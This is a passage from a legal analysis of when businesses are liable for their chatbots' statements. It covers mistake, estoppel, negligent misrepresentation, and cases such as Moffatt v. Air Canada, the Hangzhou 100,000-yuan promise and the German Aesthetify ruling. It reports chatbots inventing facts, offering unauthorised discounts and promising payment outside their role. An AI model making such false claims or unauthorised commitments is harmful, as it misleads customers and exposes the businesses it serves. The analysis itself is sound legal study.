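Contract law offers the store a separate defense, unilateral mistake. Under § 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party who was mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract can avoid the contract if the mistake materially affects the exchange to that party's disadvantage and that party does not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either enforcement must be unconscionable, or the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or been at fault in causing it.

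The part about reason to know adds little here. A customer who had reason to know that the price was a mistake did not reasonably believe it, so her claim has already failed. Unconscionability matters more, because it can release a store from a deal with an innocent customer. A C$7,000 loss is unlikely to meet that standard for a BMW dealer. But Desai and Riedl note that AI agents, being fast, might err at a greater rate and cost than people. Suppose the furniture store's chatbot sells 400 sofas at half price in one night. Each buyer could reasonably have thought the sofas were on sale, but the combined losses could ruin the store. It is unclear whether a court would add up the losses or consider each $500 loss separately.

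The store also has to show that it did not bear the risk of the mistake. Under § 154 of the same Restatement, a party bears that risk if it knew its knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. A business that lets a language model quote prices, knowing that such models make things up, at least comes close to meeting that test. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who never tried this defense. When his customer-service software misquoted prices, he honored them and kept testing the software for further errors.

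An economic argument supports leaving most of these losses with the deployer. Rasmusen (2004) argues in *Agency Law and Contract Formation* that agency law tends to put the cost of an agent's mistake on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In his model, a mistake costs X and happens with probability f(c_p, c_t), where c_p and c_t are what the principal and the third party spend on care. More care by either lowers the probability, with diminishing returns. The ideal is to minimize the expected loss plus the cost of preventing it, f(c_p, c_t)X + c_p + c_t. Simple rules don't achieve this, because third parties would stop being careful if an agent's mistakes never affected the contract, and principals would stop being careful if mistakes always voided it.

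Rasmusen thinks the principal is usually the cheaper avoider, since it picks, instructs and monitors the agent, and can spread the cost of testing him over many deals. The third party's one advantage is that she is on the spot and can notice gross errors or call the principal to ask. In one of his examples, *Butler v. Maples* (1869), an agent with instructions to buy cotton at an average of 30 cents a pound agreed to pay 40. Fire destroyed 90 of the 144 bales before anyone could load them, and the US Supreme Court made the principal pay. It was impractical for the seller to hold up the sale and ask about secret instructions. The agent had exceeded his limit by a third, about as much as Quinn exceeded the dealer's valuation.

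Rasmusen's reasoning about human agents also applies to chatbots. BMW Toronto could have had an employee check the figure before it went out, and it now says that only employees will present buy-back offers. A trade editorial, Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), lists approval thresholds and clear limits on authority among the controls that could likely have prevented the error. Giacomelli could have phoned to check, but a chatbot is of little use if every customer has to phone as well. In Watsonville and in Britain, however, the easiest precaution was for the customer to stop.

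A store can't motivate software with a bonus or the threat of dismissal, as a principal usually can with a human agent. But it has a better way to control discounts, because it can program the checkout to refuse any above 10%, whatever the chatbot writes.

### Warnings, and what everyone knows about chatbots

Many businesses now put a line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes. Such a notice counts in the deployer's favor because it is itself a manifestation and reaches the customer before she relies on anything. Helms and colleagues think a disclosure the customer must acknowledge could make the chatbot's false statements harder to enforce. They also suggest saying expressly that the chatbot cannot bind the company.

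Hinojosa objects that such boilerplate would undermine the reliance that apparent authority protects, especially when the business presents the chatbot as its official service channel. A University of Sydney (2026) commentary makes a similar complaint about Olive, the chatbot of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. The company promoted Olive as trusted and convenient but tells users who open the chat that it may make mistakes. Even Helms and colleagues concede that disclosures might defeat the purpose of having a chatbot.

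The effect of a notice depends heavily on its wording. "May make mistakes" applies equally to a correct delivery date and a false discount, so it gives the customer no reason to doubt one more than the other. But suppose she reads "This assistant cannot change prices" and the chatbot then offers her 20% off. Unlike the sales clerk's customer, she knows about the limit and has reason to doubt the offer. If the store honors chat discounts for six months, however, its conduct will count for more than the notice. A vague warning may even hurt the store if it pleads mistake, because the warning is evidence that the store knew about the risk.

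A customer in 2026 has almost certainly heard that chatbots make mistakes. It seems fairer to expect customers to check surprising answers, such as an 80% discount, and leave them free to believe ordinary ones than to treat all reliance on a chatbot as unreasonable. The store also knows that chatbots make mistakes, and everyone knows that sales clerks do too. If general fallibility were enough to defeat reliance, a store could choose which of its chatbot's sales to honor, which apparent authority is meant to prevent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian tribunal accepted that a customer had reasonably relied on an airline's chatbot.

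None of this would have helped BMW Toronto, because Giacomelli thought he was texting a person. The dealer has said it will make sure customers know when they are dealing with AI. Doing so is honest, and it will also give the dealer a somewhat better argument in a future dispute.

### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court has taken the argument from fallibility much further, though it applied Chinese law, which has no connection with the Restatement. The court published its account of the case on December 29, 2025. A man named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the chatbot kept stating that the campus existed. When Liang produced contrary evidence, it said that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested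 that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim and gave three reasons for refusing to enforce the promise, which CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) sets out:

1. An AI system has no legal personality in China, so it cannot make a binding declaration of its own.
2. The promise was not the company's declaration either. The chatbot was not its agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had used it as a "programmatic tool" to convey a decision to pay compensation.
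3. Because the output of generative AI is uncertain and probabilistic, Liang could not reasonably rely on it as a commitment by the company.

The first reason matches comment e, but the Restatement also treats the program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it. A shop would find the second reason much harder to invoke. The Hangzhou provider ran a general-purpose chatbot, which people ask about anything, and had not put it in charge of compensation claims. A shop's service desk exists to tell customers what the shop will do for them, and the Utah warranty company had put its chat in charge of claims. That is close to the "programmatic tool" that was missing in Hangzhou. A shop could still argue that it never decided on the particular discount its chatbot offered, and the court's wording gives that argument some support. Comment e does not support it, because whether a malfunction binds the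 user does not depend on whether anyone anticipated it.

The court based its third reason on "general social perceptions and transaction practices", and people have different expectations of a general-purpose chatbot than of a car dealer that texts them a price. If the reason applied regardless of those expectations, it would defeat nearly every customer, because a shop's chatbot may run on the same kind of model. The Hangzhou company had also put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and Liang already had proof that the chatbot was making things up when it promised him the money. If Quinn had first insisted that BMW made a model that doesn't exist, Giacomelli would have had trouble with § 3.11(2) as well.

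## Estoppel and misrepresentation as other routes to liability

Suppose the furniture store tests a software vendor's chatbot and then drops the project. The vendor leaves the trial version running on its own demonstration page, under the store's name. A customer finds the page through a search engine, and the chatbot sells her the $1,000 sofa for $800, with delivery on Friday. The store doesn't know about the order. On Thursday, she gives her old sofa away.

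She would struggle to show apparent authority, because the store never presented this chatbot to the public. Section 2.05 of the Restatement, on estoppel, is meant for cases like hers. As the American Law Institute words it, a business is liable when four conditions hold:

1. The business has made no manifestation that the actor has authority as an agent, and it is not already liable as a party to the deal on some other ground.
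2. The third party believes that the deal is on the business's account.
3. This belief justifiably induces her to make a detrimental change in position.
4. The business caused the belief intentionally or carelessly. Alternatively, it had notice of the belief, and that people might act on it, and did not take reasonable steps to tell them the facts.

As with apparent authority, a court would have to apply the section to software by analogy. The customer changed her position by giving away her old sofa. It is less clear that she was justified in doing so, because the page was at the vendor's web address. The store was probably careless if it ended the project without asking the vendor to take the page down. How much the store would owe her is also unclear, because the section provides only that it would be "subject to liability". That could mean the $200 discount or just the value of the sofa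 she gave away.

### Reliance

Apparent authority, unlike estoppel, requires no change in position. If the chatbot on the store's own site agrees to $800 and the store cancels ten minutes later, the customer has lost only the bargain. She can still hold the store to the $800 price under § 2.03, but she would get nothing under § 2.05.

Some courts blur this difference. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction on apparent agency, revised in March 2025, the plaintiff must have relied on the principal's words or conduct to her detriment, for example by giving away her sofa. If she did, the principal is liable "just as if the principal had authorized the agent from the outset". The instruction combines the reliance that estoppel requires with the full liability that apparent authority brings.

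In *The Double Doctrine Agent*, Wade (2007) complained that courts treat these doctrines as interchangeable, and proposed merging estoppel with apparent agency in a narrower sense. Apparent agency in this sense is a rule from the previous Restatement that makes a business liable for the torts of someone it has held out as its agent. Wade would drop that rule and redraft § 2.05 to cover the same cases. Since both doctrines already require reliance, the merger would make little difference to plaintiffs. Adding a reliance requirement to apparent authority itself would be a bigger change, because a store could then escape any chatbot sale it cancelled before the customer relied on it.

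### The cases left for § 2.05

§ 2.05 will not apply to most chatbot disputes, because its first condition excludes a business that has made a manifestation of authority, and putting a chatbot on one's own website usually is one. Even a retired chatbot can fall under apparent authority. If a store launches a new chatbot but leaves the old one online at a separate web address, quoting last year's prices, customers who find the old one are still relying on something the store showed them, just as they would be with a fired clerk who is still at the counter.

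A reseller's chatbot is a better candidate for estoppel. Suppose a shop that sells several brands gives its chatbot a sofa manufacturer's name, and the chatbot promises a ten-year guarantee from the manufacturer. A customer relies on the promise and passes up a cheaper sofa. If the manufacturer only supplied the sofas and knows nothing of the chatbot, it neither caused nor had notice of her belief that the chatbot acts for it, and her claim is against the shop. That changes once customers start sending claims under the guarantee to the manufacturer, because it then has notice. Reasonable steps would include telling the shop to rename the chatbot and posting a correction on the manufacturer's own site.

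The order-tracking chatbot that keeps promising refunds is harder to classify. The store has made a manifestation about deliveries but none about refunds. A literal reading of the first condition might exclude estoppel because the store gave the chatbot *some* apparent role. It makes more sense to ask whether the store made a manifestation covering the kind of deal in dispute. Otherwise a store that presented its chatbot to customers would be less exposed to liability than one that never did.

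Suppose the store's chat logs show forty customers thanking this chatbot for refunds and saying they have ordered replacements elsewhere. If a manager reads the logs and does nothing, the store has notice of what the customers believe and what they are doing because of it. Estoppel fits this case better than apparent authority, because a customer who doesn't know that the manager has read the logs can infer little from his silence. The silence might still support apparent authority, since under comment b to § 1.03, which Wade quotes, silence can count as a manifestation when a reasonable person would object to the inference others will draw.

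A store may have notice of what its chatbot told customers even if nobody reads the logs, because notice includes having reason to know a fact, and the store could find these conversations by searching for the word "refund". Still, holding thousands of transcripts isn't the same as having been told what is in them. Section 5.03 of the Restatement ordinarily imputes to a principal what its agent learns on the job, so the store would ordinarily have had notice of these conversations if a clerk had held them. A chatbot isn't an agent and has no knowledge to impute. A store that replaces clerks with software may therefore have notice of less, even though it now has a written record of every conversation.

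I doubt that courts would let a store benefit for long from leaving its chatbot's logs unread, and they don't need to stretch the idea of notice to prevent it. Section 2.05 also covers beliefs that a business carelessly causes, and unread logs are fairly good evidence of carelessness even though they are weak evidence of notice. A store that lets a chatbot talk to customers for six months without anyone sampling its answers will find it hard to show that it was careful.

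### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Estoppel under § 2.05 concerns a customer's false belief that a transaction is on the business's behalf. Often the customer correctly believes she is dealing with the business, but its chatbot has misinformed her about something else. The tort of negligent misrepresentation covers false information given carelessly, and it was the basis for the best-known chatbot decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case under Canadian law and did not consider the Restatement.

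Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. An Air Canada employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying after travel.

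Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the full fare and applied for the reduction on November 17, the day before the flight home. Months of e-mails followed, and in February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summed this up as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own ...", and called it "a remarkable submission". *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) attributes the phrase to the airline, as many others have. But the tribunal introduced it with "In effect", and noted that Air Canada never explained its position.

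The tribunal answered that a chatbot is just part of the website, and that the company is responsible for all of it. It found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline also pointed to the terms of its tariff but did not submit them as evidence, so that defense failed.

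### What the award measured

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages calculation contains two C$10 errors. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which add up to C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36. It also put the reduced cost of the outbound flight at C$474.23, although the components it listed add up to C$464.23. With both errors corrected, Moffatt would have received C$670.88 in damages.

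The damages equal the full price less the bereavement price, which is what Moffatt would have received if the tribunal had enforced the chatbot's statement as a promise. Yet the tribunal said it was putting Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation. That would give the same sum if Moffatt, correctly informed, would have obtained the discount before flying. But the tribunal found that Moffatt would not have flown last-minute at the full fare. Someone who stays home saves the whole C$1,640.36 but gets no trip, so the damages should depend on what the flights were worth.

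The tribunal treated C$380, before taxes and charges, as the market value of each flight. That is doubtful, because C$380 was a discounted bereavement fare and last-minute seats usually sell for more. If the seats were worth the ordinary fare, which Moffatt paid, Moffatt lost nothing under this formula. The result seems fair to me, but it looks more like enforcing a promise than compensating for a tort.

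American customers may not be treated as generously, because § 552B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* excludes the benefit of the plaintiff's bargain with the defendant from damages for negligent misrepresentation. Enforcing the BMW chatbot's offer would have given Giacomelli over C$7,000 more than the dealer's own top price. If the dealer had only had to compensate him for losses from relying on the offer, it might have owed him nothing, since he still had the car.

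Misrepresentation also fits a chatbot's false statements of fact better than its offers. Air Canada's chatbot gave false information about an existing policy. If a store's chatbot offers a customer 20% off a sofa, that offer is a promise, and it isn't false merely because the store later refuses to honor it. To enforce the promise, the customer needs contract law, and therefore apparent authority or something like it.

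### A tort with nobody to commit it

If a human clerk misdescribes the refund policy, an American customer can rely on § 7.08. It makes a principal vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong, when an agent commits a tort while dealing with a third party on or purportedly on the principal's behalf, and actions taken with apparent authority constitute the tort or help conceal it. The store is therefore liable for the clerk's carelessness even if it trained him well.

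A chatbot can't be negligent, because it owes nobody a duty of care. Section 7.08 makes a principal liable for an agent's tort, so without such a tort the store isn't liable under it. Section 7.07, on employees, doesn't apply either, because it defines an employee as a kind of agent. Schneier and Sanders want the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, but for either section to apply, the software would also have to be capable of committing a tort.

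The customer must therefore prove that the store itself was negligent, for example in how it tested or supervised the chatbot. This makes her worse off than the clerk's customer. A store that tested its chatbot thoroughly and still got one false answer may have taken reasonable care, and would then owe her nothing in negligence. This problem is harder to see in *Moffatt* because the tribunal did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested its chatbot. It found a lack of care largely because the airline could not justify the conflict between two parts of its site. An airline with test records might have had a stronger defence.

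Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity would also have been weak under the Restatement. In an e-mail to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hoyle (2024) pointed out that even if the chatbot were a separate person, the airline had given it apparent authority to answer customers by placing it on the website. Hoyle is an English barrister and was not discussing § 7.08. But that section requires an agent that is a person responsible for its own actions, so the airline's argument, if correct, would have made an American customer's case easier.

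### Hamm and Munich

Two German courts avoided the problem in May 2026 by treating the software's words as the company's own. Neither court applied the Restatement, and neither case involved a customer trying to enforce a promise.

The first case concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. Its managing directors, known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot on the company's website said yes and offered an appointment. It also called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine", a title that does not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued under unfair competition law.

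Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from accurate company material. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm considered the chatbot a technical means of communication under the company's control. The court saw proof of that control in the fact that Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter after the association complained. It relied on a 2021 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from users' answers. In that case too, a company had decided to offer the service without any person deciding on the individual output.

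The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if foreseeability mattered, because patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications and a careful business would have realized that the chatbot might invent an answer. The court also did not accept that consumers know to distrust AI. It thought that many trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would be unlikely to have installed a chatbot if its customers felt otherwise. This is nearly the opposite of the Hangzhou court's view. The court did not decide what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions, as the visitor to the Watsonville dealership did.

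The court granted an injunction and awarded the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter. The judgment was not final in June, and the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

In the second case, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, considered AI summaries shown above Google's search results that had linked a publishing house to subscription scams and unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, so the court treated it as Google's own statement. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the chance to check a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. It granted most of the interim injunction. Google told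 Xpert.Digital (2026) that it would appeal.

The Munich judgment is also relevant to notice. The court was willing to consider that Google might have to check a summary only after someone had complained. But the publisher had complained by e-mail, been told that Google couldn't process complaints at that address, and complained again through the online form. By analogy, a store that received complaints about its chatbot but didn't act on them could not easily argue under § 2.05 that it lacked notice.

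Both courts come close to the Restatement's treatment of software as an instrumentality, but they go no further than attributing the software's statements to the company. An injunction stops a company from repeating a falsehood, and a court can grant one even if no customer relied on the falsehood and the company made no promise to perform.

### The position in the United States

A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars one of the defenses that failed in Germany. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), it applies to civil cases in which a plaintiff claims that AI caused harm. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

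The statute removes a defense but doesn't create a new claim. It doesn't make a chatbot an agent under § 7.08, and a customer suing for negligent misrepresentation must still prove negligence. The store may argue that it could not have foreseen the false answer, which carries some weight against a negligence claim but none against a claim based on apparent authority.

DLA Piper thinks *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling may point toward courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots say. That conclusion is premature for damages, because the tribunal in *Moffatt* required a lack of care, even if it found one easily, and the Hamm ruling awarded no damages to any customer.

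In June 2026 the firm knew of no similar American decision, but a federal court had already ruled on a chatbot's promises in *Smith v. Substack* (2024). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) quotes the ruling at length. Smith had sent Substack, a publishing platform, twenty to thirty e-mails about a blog that he said disparaged him, and got no reply. He then asked the support chatbot whether Substack responded to complaints. It answered, "Yes, we respond to all complaints," but Substack still didn't respond.

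Smith sued for promissory estoppel, which enforces a promise on which someone has relied to their detriment. Unlike § 2.05, it does not depend on a mistaken belief about who is behind a deal. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, of the federal court in Northern California, dismissed the claim for good. He found the promise too indefinite because the chatbot had not said how or when Substack would respond. He also found that Smith had not shown detrimental reliance. Smith said the assurances had led him to file a new police complaint, which he later withdrew, but the judge did not consider the wasted time and phone call substantial enough.

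Smith would have lost for both reasons even if an employee had sent the same replies. The judge did not rely on the fact that software had made the promise, and he did not need to decide whether such a promise could bind Substack. A customer who had been quoted a definite price and had already given away a sofa would have a much better case.

There appears to have been no later American ruling on a chatbot's promise as of early December 2026. The nearest development came in July, when Google failed to get Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck is suing for defamation, which doesn't require him to have relied on anything the software said.
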